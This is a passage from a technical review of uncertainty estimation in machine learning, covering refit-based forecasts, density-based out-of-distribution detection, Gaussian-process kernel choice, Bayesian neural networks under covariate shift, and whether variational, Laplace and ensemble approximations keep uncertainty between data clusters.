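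In the warning-light example, refitting with "wet" for a morning with the light on gives q₁ = 1, and refitting with "dry" gives q₁ = 0. Each label gets probability 1 from its own refitted model, so the forecast is 50%. With the light off, 70 of the 100 recorded mornings were wet. Refitting with "wet" gives that label probability 71/101, and refitting with "dry" gives that label probability 31/101. Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives a forecast of 71/102, or 69.6%, for "wet". This equals the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior on q₀, although the method uses no explicit prior.

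In the humidity model, sigmoid(wx), ordinary maximum likelihood makes the forecast approach 100% at every positive reading. The table shows the results of refitting on the original two mornings and on 100 copies of each.

| Humidity reading x | Forecast after 2 mornings | Forecast after 200 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73% | 84% |
| 1 | 75% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |
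| 1,000 | 50% | 53% |

The forecast approaches 50% far from the data, while the Laplace approximation levelled off at 79% after two mornings. But after 200 mornings, the forecast at x = 1,000 is cautious only because the model refitted with a dry morning there no longer fits the data. That one morning would add an enormous loss if w stayed well above zero, so refitting sets w almost to zero. The refitted model then gives "dry" a probability of 90% at x = 1,000, but it forecasts about 50% for all 200 real mornings. The method doesn't check whether a refitted model still fits the training set well.

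More flexible models can often fit any label for a new point while still fitting the training data. Zhou shows this for logistic regression with two inputs, where the forecast is exactly 50% whenever a straight line can separate the classes whichever label the new point is given. A large network can fit almost any label at almost any input, so its forecasts would be close to equal probabilities even where extrapolation is reasonable. Zhou and Levine limit this with a penalty on the weights, which makes each refit a MAP estimate and so reintroduces a prior.

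Refitting a large network for every label of every new input is also far too slow. Zhou and Levine's amortised version computes a Gaussian approximation to the posterior once, then uses it in place of the training set in each refit. This version therefore relies on the approximate Bayesian inference that the original avoids. With one image network, it took 0.37 seconds per prediction, while a normal prediction took 0.0013 seconds and a single pass of ordinary retraining took 102 seconds.

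On heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this version was much better calibrated than averaging predictions over the same Gaussian posterior, but it was slightly underconfident on the ordinary test images. Accuracy falls on corrupted images, so any method that lowers confidence everywhere would improve calibration there. The result is therefore only moderate evidence that the method detects unfamiliar inputs.

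### Density models

We could also fit a second model to the inputs by maximum likelihood and have the classifier refuse to predict wherever that model's density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it used per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher density. It used 3.46 bits for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 for images of house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image had roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on images of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of density model had the same problem.

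Part of the explanation is that a region can have high density but contain little probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but almost all its samples lie at a distance of about 55 from it. A test that rejects low-density points would therefore accept the origin, although samples almost never fall near it. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the higher density of house numbers partly to their smaller variance, which puts them nearer the centre. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that regions of very high density can contain almost no probability if the data lie near low-dimensional surfaces. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues combine the density with an estimate of the local dimension, and report results that match or beat the best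 earlier ones using the same density models.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that even an exact density can be misleading because it depends on the scale used to record the data. Suppose a morning humidity reading x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, so that 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. If the instrument records x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1/(2x²), and a morning with x = 0.1 has 81 times the density of one with x = 0.9. A rule that rejects low densities would therefore reject different mornings depending on the instrument.

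A ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem, because a change of units multiplies both by the same factor. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) interprets several later fixes as ratios, in which the density of the training data is divided by an assumed density of unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers use a model of background statistics for the second density, and others use a general file compressor. Under this interpretation, using plain likelihood amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over all possible inputs. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that plain likelihood is the best possible detector if that assumption is true. The assumption is false when the unfamiliar inputs are images of house numbers.

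The optimal prediction under outlier exposure depends on the same ratio, p_in/p_out, so a classifier can learn this ratio without modelling either density. Hendrycks and colleagues also used outliers to improve a density model trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 16% to 76%, though it was still a mediocre detector.

The original failure still has no agreed explanation. *Resultant* (2024) calls the fundamental reasons unresolved and notes that the popular explanation, that simpler images get higher densities, doesn't explain the failure on datasets of similar complexity. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the main fixes since 2019 for basing each decision on only one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood.

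### Coverage and scale

The main objection to training on unfamiliar inputs is that there are too many of them. A grid with ten values per dimension has 10ᵈ points in d dimensions. This gives 10¹³ points for the 13 inputs of the Boston house-price data and 10³⁰⁷² for a small colour photograph, so no auxiliary dataset could cover more than a negligible part of the space.

Advocates reply that real inputs occupy only a small part of the space. Almost every possible image is static, which no camera would produce. Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments support this reply. Detection barely changed when they used only 50,000 of the 80 million web images. When they took their outliers from CIFAR-100 instead, going from 10 classes to 30 helped considerably, but using more than 50 hardly improved the results further.

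The reply is weaker for tables of measurements, where a data-entry error can produce a combination of values that nobody has collected. It also doesn't cover an adversary who searches for inputs outside the auxiliary data, as the search around CEDA's noise images showed.

The argument from scale is that if real inputs occupy a limited region, training on enough data from that region leaves few inputs unfamiliar. In Young's warning-light construction, about 11.5 billion examples would remove nearly all the uncertainty about a kind of input that makes up one example in a billion. That is a lot of examples, but not an absurd number for web text. The model also learns the right answer from these examples, which it would not learn from a penalty towards equal probabilities. But even training on all existing text would not cover later events.

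Language models are the main test of this argument. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model on a set of multiple-choice exam questions. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences, the error was 0.074. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains that base models are well calibrated because training on log loss should leave no easy gains from rescaling. Błasiok and colleagues give much the same explanation for classifiers. Post-training uses other objectives, so this explanation no longer applies.

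Good calibration on exam questions is also weak evidence of good calibration on harder or less familiar ones. In Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very difficult questions, post-trained models stated their confidence in each answer, and every model in the original comparison had a calibration error above 70 percentage points. The benchmark includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so the results overstate how overconfident models are on difficult questions in general. But they do show that models trained on a large share of the public web can still be confidently wrong near the limits of their knowledge.

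## Is the prior's uncertainty away from the data right, or only large?

A model that forecasts a 50% chance of rain on every unusual morning is never overconfident on those mornings, but its forecasts are useless. A good remedy for overconfidence should make a model uncertain to the right degree. Sceptics of Bayesian methods doubt that a prior can do this, because the posterior equals the prior where the training data carry no information, so its uncertainty there is only as good as the prior's.

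The earlier example with a single reading of y = 1 at x = 0 shows how much depends on the kernel. The table uses squared-exponential priors with three length scales. The last column gives the chance that the interval contains the true value at x = 3 if the function comes from the prior with length scale 1.

| Length scale | Mean at x = 3 | Variance at x = 3 | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
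| 1 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | −1.95 to 1.97 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.96 to 2.16 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.34 to 1.55 | 31% |

The reading is equally probable under all three length scales, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. Choosing too short a length scale is safer but makes the interval too wide. If the true length scale is 10 and the model uses 1, the interval almost always contains the true value but is more than three times as wide as necessary.

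Advocates of Gaussian processes accept that coverage depends on the kernel. They reply that nobody has to guess it, because the data can choose.

### Letting the data choose the kernel

The usual way to choose is to maximise the marginal likelihood. Writing M for K + σ²I, the covariance matrix of the n observations, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀM⁻¹y − ½ log|M| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term measures how well the kernel fits the outputs. The second is a complexity penalty, which is larger for kernels that spread their probability over many different datasets.

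Two readings, at x = 0 and x = 1 with the same noise as before, are enough to show this. If both readings equal 1, the marginal likelihood is about 2.5 times higher for a length scale of 3 than for a length scale of 1. If they are 1 and −1, it is about 220,000 times higher for the length scale of 1, because a slowly varying function can't change that fast.

But the marginal likelihood is itself a likelihood, and maximising it is also called type-II maximum likelihood. It is the probability of the observed outputs at the observed inputs. It depends on the kernel only through K, whose entries are the kernel's values at pairs of training inputs. So the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on the kernel's values at inputs outside the data, just as the likelihood in the warning-light example didn't depend on q₁, the chance of rain with the light on.

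A length scale learned from March temperatures affects the July forecast only because the squared-exponential kernel uses the same length scale everywhere. That is an assumption we can't test with the March readings.

### Two kernels that agree on all the data

Young compares two Gaussian-process priors, both with mean zero and a squared-exponential correlation with length scale 1. Under the flat prior, the function's standard deviation is 1 everywhere. Under the widening prior, it is also 1 between −3 and 3, but grows by 0.25 per unit of distance beyond that range, reaching 1.25 at x = 4 and 2.25 at x = 8. All the training inputs lie between −3 and 3, where the two kernels are identical, so any dataset has exactly the same marginal likelihood under both priors. No amount of data from this range can therefore change the odds between them.

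Young's measure of epistemic uncertainty is here the mutual information between a new reading and which prior is true. At x = 4 it rises from 0.01154 nats after 2 readings to 0.01446 after 32. It can rise with more data because readings near the edge of the interval make the two priors' predictions differ more. Before any data, both priors predict 0 at x = 4. After a reading of 1 at x = 3, the flat prior predicts 0.58 and the widening prior 0.73.

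The variance at x = 4 still falls under each prior, as it always does with a fixed kernel. The increase in doubt about the kernel is also small and fades with distance. At x = 8, the mutual information stays at 0.1155 nats for every sample size Young tried. The more important point for the dispute is that data from inside the interval never reduce the mutual information.

Data do distinguish between priors whose differences are visible inside the interval. Young also compared two kernels whose variances are 1 and 4 everywhere. The readings soon show which is right, and the epistemic uncertainty at x = 8 falls. A statistical test detected this fall as the number of readings rose from 2 to 24 in all ten runs with this pair, but in none of ten runs with the flat and widening priors. The test requires knowing the candidate priors in advance, so it can't show that a kernel chosen for a real problem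 is correct.

Some mistakes about the kernel don't affect forecasts far from the data. For example, two squared-exponential kernels that differ only in length scale return to the same mean and variance there.

A Bayesian could also average over the flat and widening priors instead of choosing one. With even odds, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.74 at x = 8, which is a fair summary if one of the two priors is right. But the even odds are also a prior, and no reading between x = −3 and x = 3 can change them.

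### Deep kernels

Maximising the marginal likelihood usually works well within the data when the kernel has only a few parameters. Deep kernel learning makes the kernel far more flexible. A network g turns each input into features and a standard kernel k compares them, so the full kernel is k(g(x), g(x′)). Training adjusts all the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood. Early researchers expected the marginal likelihood's complexity penalty to prevent overfitting.

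Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested this on 200 readings of a one-dimensional curve. An ordinary squared-exponential kernel fitted the curve smoothly. The deep kernel gave a jagged fit that extrapolated wildly outside the data, and different random starts led to different fits. The same network trained on squared error, with no Bayesian treatment, overfitted less, so being "somewhat Bayesian", in their phrase, gave a worse result here.

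An extreme case shows how a flexible kernel can avoid the penalty. Let the kernel be g(x)g(x′), so that every function under the prior is a multiple w·g(x) of a single curve, and suppose the network makes g pass exactly through all n training outputs. The log marginal likelihood then includes the term −(n − 1) log σ, which grows without limit as the noise level σ shrinks towards zero. For 200 readings, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the log marginal likelihood by about 458. The data also fix w almost exactly at 1, so the posterior variance is close to zero even far beyond the data. Although the posterior is exact for this kernel, the curve is overfitted and its predictions are too certain.

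Ober and colleagues explain their result differently. If the kernel's overall scale is adjustable, its best value always makes the data-fit term equal to −n/2. Kernels then seem to differ only in their complexity penalty, and an easy way to reduce that penalty is to make all the training points highly correlated, including those that should be unrelated.

The researchers who had introduced deep kernel learning under that name in 2016 dispute this explanation. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best scale depends on the rest of the kernel. If M̂ is the covariance matrix before scaling, substituting the best scale gives

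log p(y) = −(n/2) log(yᵀM̂⁻¹y / n) − ½ log|M̂| + constant

The first term still measures fit, so extra correlation doesn't always raise the marginal likelihood. For the two readings of 1 and −1, raising the length scale from 1 to 3 gains 0.82 from the smaller penalty but loses 1.84 in fit. This is a good objection to the general argument, but it doesn't apply to the jagged fit, because a network can move points with similar outputs close together in feature space, which raises their correlation with little loss of fit.

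Wilson and colleagues agree that the marginal likelihood can favour models that generalise badly. They recommend careful training, and suggest scoring a kernel by how well it predicts some of the data after conditioning on the rest. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) also warns that a deep kernel can overfit while its complexity penalty looks low. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches helped, and that a posterior over the network's weights could correct the failures. But such a posterior requires a prior on the weights, and the data may not constrain some weights either.

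### Unfamiliar inputs with predictable answers

Researchers often judge Bayesian neural networks by whether they are more uncertain about out-of-distribution inputs. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even exact Bayesian inference gives no general reason to expect this. Their simplest example has only two possible functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once enough data from a small region show that g is right, epistemic uncertainty vanishes everywhere, including at unobserved inputs.

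With a squared-exponential kernel, uncertainty works as a detector of unfamiliar inputs in problems with few input dimensions, because the posterior variance is low only near the training inputs. Many network priors don't behave this way. One example is an infinitely wide ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and no biases, scaled so that the prior variance at x = 1 is 1. Its kernel is xx′ if the two inputs have the same sign and zero otherwise. After one observation at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.0099 at x = 1 but only 0.000099 at x = 0.1. A detector based on variance would therefore rate the unobserved input as more familiar than the observed one.

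D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour on images, using the exact posterior for an infinitely wide ReLU network trained on 1,000 images of two digits. They compared the most uncertain test digit with the least uncertain picture of clothing, and the digit had much higher uncertainty. This shows that such reversals happen, but not how common they are. In small problems, finite networks sampled with an accurate but slow method had much the same pattern of uncertainty as infinite ones.

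They also describe a conflict between detection and accuracy. For data from a periodic function, they compared a squared-exponential kernel with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had a higher log marginal likelihood (−23.5 against −27.6) and about half the squared error on test data. But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training inputs, so choosing the kernel by marginal likelihood would select the worse detector.

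Whether this is a fault depends on what the uncertainty is for. If temperatures repeat every year, a model with ten years of records should be confident about the average for next July, although next July's dates lie outside its training inputs. A detection benchmark would count that confidence as an error. The AUROC scores in earlier sections have the same limitation, because they measure whether a method is more uncertain on unfamiliar images, but not whether the amount of uncertainty is right.

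### Weights that keep their prior

The null-space posterior described earlier deliberately keeps the full prior variance in weight directions that the training data do not constrain. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, show that this variance can do serious harm. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes close to exact inference, so the harm is unlikely to come from a crude approximation. The table gives the accuracy of the averaged predictions and of the MAP estimate.

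| Training data | Test images | Bayesian neural network | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Heavily pixelated | 44% | 69% |
| 50 MNIST digits | Ordinary | 53.4% | 66.4% |
| 100 MNIST digits | Ordinary | 65.4% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 MNIST digits | Ordinary | 90.3% | 90.2% |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian network was more than 5 points better than the MAP estimate, so the harm comes from the change in the inputs.

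In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so the data don't constrain their first-layer weights. The posterior for those weights is the prior, whereas the MAP estimate sets them to zero. Suppose a new image has noise of standard deviation 0.5 on 400 such pixels. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for MNIST weights, so the noise adds a random amount to each hidden unit's input, with standard deviation 0.1 × 0.5 × √400 = 1.

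Averaging over many weight samples doesn't cancel this, because a ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A unit that would have output 0 now outputs 0.40 on average. In a model linear in its parameters, however, the random contributions do average to zero, and the mean prediction equals the MAP prediction. Gaussian-process regression therefore largely avoids the problem.

The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, as when two sensors always give the same reading. Noise tends to break such patterns, while rotating or shifting an image tends to preserve them. This matches the results, in which the Bayesian networks did much better with rotation than with noise.

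Lower accuracy might be acceptable if the networks' predictions were suitably uncertain. On average, the smaller CIFAR-10 networks had better log loss and calibration than the MAP estimate. But under strong corruption they were much worse than deep ensembles, and on the most heavily pixelated images they were worse than the MAP estimate on both measures. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good model shouldn't be so unsure about images that are still clearly recognisable.

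Their repaired prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. A direction in which the inputs never varied gets a prior variance of only ε, so new variation in that direction has almost no effect. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles on many of the corruptions. They still did worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast.

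The repair replaces one assumption about unseen changes with nearly the opposite one. In the warning-light model, sigmoid(a + bx), a Gaussian prior on b with standard deviation 5 lowers the averaged forecast from 70% to about 56% when the light comes on. With the repaired prior, the forecast stays at 70%. That is right if the light has a faulty switch, but the extra doubt is justified if the light comes on before dry weather. Records from mornings with the light off are consistent with both possibilities.

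The repaired prior can also worsen predictions under a different kind of shift. In one test, ten pixels identified the digit perfectly in the training images but not in the test images. A fully connected network with the repaired prior had 87.0% accuracy and a log loss of 1.15, compared with 90.8% and 0.60 for the ordinary Gaussian prior. Those pixels varied strongly in training, so the repaired prior made large weights on them more likely.

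Leftover uncertainty about weights isn't always harmful. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies ReLU networks with more hidden units than they need. One unit's output can be split between two units in any proportion without changing the function, so the weights of those two units stay uncertain even with unlimited data, while the predictions become certain. The weights on black pixels are different because they affect the predictions when those pixels are no longer black.

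### Priors learned from old estimates

If nobody can choose a good prior by hand, one can be learned from a large archive instead. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) examines this approach in seismic and medical imaging, where the true image is rarely available. Researchers there often train a generative model on images that an older method reconstructed from measurements, then use that model as the prior for new reconstructions.

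Instruments miss some features entirely. Suppose an image is two numbers, u and v, and the instrument measures only their sum. The older method had to assume a distribution for the difference u − v, perhaps one with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the archive contains random samples from the older method's posterior, a model trained on it will improve on the older method's assumptions about the sum. But Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that the model's distribution for the difference, given the sum, remains the one the older method assumed, however many measurements went into the archive.

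If the assumed standard deviation is s and the true one is s*, with the mean correct, a stated 95% interval for the difference has an actual coverage of

2Φ(1.96 s/s*) − 1

where Φ is again the cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. For a true standard deviation of 2, this is 67%.

Most archives keep only the best reconstruction for each measurement, which is worse. Every image with the same sum then has the same difference, so the learned prior gives the difference no uncertainty. In simulations of seismic imaging and groundwater flow, intervals from priors trained on such archives contained the truth less often for features the instrument couldn't measure than for features it could. Priors trained on true images showed no such gap.

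More measurements with the same instrument can't reveal the error, because true distributions that differ only in u − v produce the same measurements. Young's flat and widening priors are indistinguishable for the same reason. A common check simulates data from the prior and tests whether the posterior recovers the simulated truth. A wrong prior can pass this check, because it tests only whether the prior and posterior are consistent with each other.

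The result is also relevant to neural processes and prior-fitted networks. Training on many datasets helps only if those datasets contain true answers for the kinds of input that will matter. If a program that assumes July is always like March reconstructed a thousand weather records, a network trained on them would learn the same mistake.

### Checking the spread of the forecasts

Where labels are available, one can at least test a model's reported epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a check called epistemic calibration for models that output several probabilities for each input, such as ensembles. It groups inputs by the whole set of probabilities, not just their average, and requires that average to match the observed frequency in every group.

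Suppose two rain models forecast 60% and 80% on some mornings, and 40% and 100% on an equal number of others. Their average forecast is 70% in both groups. If it rains on 80% of the mornings in the first group and 60% in the second, it rains on 70% overall, so the ensemble passes an ordinary calibration check. It fails Hoarau's check because the average forecast is wrong in each group.

Hoarau shows that the check is equivalent to requiring the variance of the forecasts in every group to equal their average squared distance from the true frequency. On the mornings with forecasts of 40% and 100%, the variance is 0.09, but the average squared distance from the true 60% is 0.10. This seems to be the test the dispute needs, because it checks whether the reported uncertainty is as large as the actual errors.

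However, the condition is weaker than it looks. For any set of forecasts,

average squared distance = variance + (true frequency − average forecast)²

The two sides of Hoarau's condition are therefore equal whenever the average forecast is right, regardless of the variance. If it rained on 70% of mornings in both groups, both would pass, even though one has nine times the other's variance. The check can show whether the average forecast is reliable at each level of disagreement, but not whether the disagreement is the right size. It also needs outcomes for the inputs being assessed, so it can't be used in a region without labels.

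### Evidence from outside the training data

More readings at the same inputs wouldn't show whether a prior's uncertainty away from those inputs is right, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as physical constraints. If conservation of energy or the geometry of an instrument limits a quantity to a narrow range, that range is valid whichever kernel is correct. A loose constraint doesn't help much. For example, knowing that the chance of rain with the warning light on lies between 0 and 1 doesn't narrow the forecast.

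Related tasks can supply tighter limits. Records from other weather stations with readings at x = 8 could show whether functions of this kind spread out beyond x = 3, as the widening prior assumes, provided the new station resembles the others in the relevant way. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad make a similar idea precise with a version of conformal prediction. They compare the learned prior's predictions with a few true images that were not in the archive and record each error relative to the stated uncertainty. If the next true image is exchangeable with 19 such references, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing a larger relative error than all of them. The largest of the 19 relative errors therefore gives an interval with at least 95% coverage even if the prior is wrong, although a bad prior makes the interval wider than necessary.

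The most direct evidence is a few labels from the new region. At x = 8, a noisy reading has a variance of 1.04 under Young's flat prior and 5.10 under the widening one. Starting from even odds, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about eight independent readings with these variances if the flat prior is true, and about three if the widening prior is true. Whichever prior is right, the readings also reduce uncertainty about the function nearby. But they provide little information about x = −8 unless the two sides behave alike, which is again an assumption about the kernel.

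## Do practical approximations keep the uncertainty when it is needed?

A prior that puts the right amount of uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs does not help if the approximate posterior loses that uncertainty. The simplest check is the gap test, which trains the model on two separate clusters of inputs and measures its uncertainty between them.

A model needn't always be more uncertain in the gap. Suppose there are just two readings, at x = −3 and x = 3, with noise variance 0.01. Exact inference then gives these posterior variances:

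| Prior | At either reading | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 1 | 0.0099 | 0.9998 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 | 0.0097 | 0.0094 |
| Line | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |

Two readings determine the middle of a line more precisely than its ends, so low uncertainty in the middle is correct under the line prior. An approximation fails the gap test only if the exact posterior for the same model is uncertain in the gap and the approximation isn't.

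### Why independent weights fail the test

Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the test to mean-field variational inference, the usual version with an independent Gaussian for each weight. They used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and noisy readings of a sine wave in two clusters. For reference, they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is nearly exact. The sampled functions agreed at the clusters and spread out between them. The mean-field network's error bars were about the same size in both places, so the approximation had removed uncertainty that the model and prior imply.

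Extra uncertainty in the gap requires weights that vary together. Take three ReLU units:

f(x) = w₁ max(0, x + 1) + w₂ max(0, x) + w₃ max(0, x − 1)

If the weights always stay in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, this function is a tent with height w₁ at x = 0, and it is zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. Giving w₁ a standard Gaussian distribution produces a variance of 1 at x = 0 and no variance outside the interval, where the data might lie. If the three weights are instead independent, with the same variances of 1, 4 and 1, the function's variance at x = 2 is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. Dividing all three weight variances by the same factor to reduce this to 0.01 would leave a variance of only 0.0004 at x = 0.

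Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can't avoid this problem. The proof is short for dropout in its common form, which leaves the input weights fixed. Write aᵢ(x) for the signal entering unit i. The output weights vary independently, so the variance of the output is

Var(b) + Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) max(0, aᵢ(x))²

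Each squared term is zero up to a bend and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The variance at any point between two inputs therefore can't exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

Mean-field inference also makes the input weights random, and the bound is slightly weaker. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of the origin, the variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs is at most the sum of their variances. The same holds on a line parallel to an axis, with distance measured from the point where that axis's coordinate is zero. Since most people centre their data, the origin often lies in the gap between clusters. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed about 0.14 between them under mean-field inference, or 0.1 under dropout.

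These limits hold for every prior, optimiser and training objective. They also apply to the function-space method of Sun and colleagues when the network has one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. A Gaussian-process prior may imply high uncertainty in the gap, but no choice of means and variances for the weights can produce it.

### Deeper networks

A second hidden layer removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance over a bounded region. For mean-field Gaussians, the construction almost fixes the weights in the first two layers, so that one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired mean and another computes √h(x), the square root of the desired variance. The output weight on the √h(x) unit has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds a variance of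 h(x) to the output without changing the mean.

Training doesn't find such solutions. Foong and colleagues compared each approximation's standard deviation with that of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, whose Gaussian-process posterior is exact, at 300 points along the line joining two clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout were often about ten times too confident between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them. Adding layers didn't help. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo agreed closely with the Gaussian process, but they could run it only for one and two hidden layers.

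They also started some networks from weight distributions that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. The usual training then removed that uncertainty, so the variational objective must be at least part of the cause. One likely reason is that the objective has no data term in the gap, while its KL penalty grows with every weight whose distribution is much narrower than the prior. Narrowing a weight's standard deviation to a hundredth of the prior's adds 4.1 nats to the penalty, so a construction that needs 200 such weights would add about 820 nats.

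### Keeping the correlations

Approximations that keep the correlations between weights do better. In Foong and colleagues' sine-wave experiments, a Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix gave low uncertainty at the clusters and high uncertainty between them. A full-covariance Gaussian over the last layer alone also gave more uncertainty in the gap. This is good evidence for Kristiadi and colleagues' view that a network need only be a little Bayesian, at least for a network this small.

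They then built a harder test from standard regression datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by its value, held out the middle third and trained on the rest. On two datasets, one on building energy and one on naval engines, the MAP estimate's average log likelihood was dozens or hundreds of nats worse than the Laplace approximation's, and mean-field inference did about as badly. For a Gaussian forecast, an error of 20 predicted standard deviations lowers the log likelihood by 200 nats. Mean-field inference had been one of the two best methods on the usual random splits of the same datasets, so those splits did not reveal this failure.

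The diagonal version of the Laplace approximation takes less computation, but it also treats the weights as independent. Linearising the network's output matters too. When Foong and colleagues sampled weights from the full-covariance Gaussian without using this first-order approximation, the fit was so poor that they left it out of the plot.

### Ensembles around a hole

The theorems don't apply to deep ensembles, which don't assume that weights are independent. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) compares several methods on data that form a ring with an empty centre. The table gives each method's average epistemic uncertainty, measured as mutual information in nats.

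| Method | In the hole | On the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Dropout | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Vashishtha's method | 1.41 | 0.18 |

Ensembles clearly pass a weak version of the gap test here, and random prior functions strengthen the effect. Vashishtha's method trains each network on randomly reweighted data plus 50 invented observations with random outputs, spread over the whole region. Its high uncertainty in the hole therefore follows fairly directly from the invented observations placed there. The comparison shows which methods distinguish the hole from the ring, but not how much uncertainty is appropriate in the hole.

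### Disagreement that vanishes

Young proves that ensemble disagreement can be wrong in two opposite ways, depending on whether training determines the prediction.

Ensemble members stop disagreeing when the training loss determines their forecast. The theorem concerns networks trained across many datasets, such as neural processes and prior-fitted networks. In the warning-light construction, the hidden fact J varies from one dataset to the next. Each dataset contains only mornings with the light off, but the network is scored on its forecast for a morning with the light on. Because log loss is strictly proper, 50% is the only best forecast. With enough training, every member of the ensemble reaches it.

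The usual measure of disagreement is the entropy of the average forecast minus the average entropy of the members' forecasts. This measure is zero if all the members forecast 50%, and 0.368 nats if half of them forecast 10% and half 90%. Samples from the posterior over J would split this way when the noise level is 0.1, and 0.368 nats is then the epistemic uncertainty. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, the measure fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368.

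The trained members give the right forecast. But someone who relied on their disagreement would conclude that the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, like that of the fair coin, and wouldn't look for records of mornings with the light on. The theorem assumes that the networks can represent the best forecast and that training reaches it. It doesn't apply to an ordinary ensemble trained on a single dataset that contains no mornings with the light on, because nothing then determines the forecast for those mornings.

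### Disagreement set by the starting weights

Young's other theorem is about this ordinary case, for linear models with more weights than training examples and no noise. Draw each member's starting weights w₀ from a Gaussian with variance α² for every weight, then run gradient descent on squared error until the fit is exact. Each step moves the weights only along combinations of the training inputs. The part of w₀ in the directions that the data leave free never changes. If P is the projection onto those directions, the variance of the members' predictions at a new input x* is

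α²‖P x*‖²

If the true weights come from a Gaussian prior with variance τ², the exact posterior variance is τ²‖P x*‖². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the exact value at every input.

If the two sensors that always agreed in training now read 1 and −1, for example, the new input lies entirely in the free direction and ‖P x*‖² is 2. With τ = 1, the correct variance is 2, but an ensemble with α = 0.1 gives 0.02 and one with α = 3 gives 18, even though every member of both fits the training data perfectly. Young checked the formula on models with 60 weights and 20 examples and found a median error of 1.9%.

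The factor is the same everywhere, so even a hundredfold error in variance wouldn't change the AUROC. Large networks aren't linear, and people often stop training early or use weight decay, so real ensembles probably lie between Young's two cases.

Randomised prior functions address the problem with α, because the fixed random function in each ensemble member can supply the variance τ² in the free directions. A penalty on the trainable part removes the influence of its starting weights. The scale of the disagreement between members then comes from a stated prior rather than an optimiser setting that people choose to make training work, although somebody still has to choose τ.

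Random functions wouldn't keep networks disagreeing if the networks are trained across many datasets. If the training loss includes forecasts for mornings with the light on, each member's trainable part learns to cancel its random function on those mornings too.

### Choosing which examples to label

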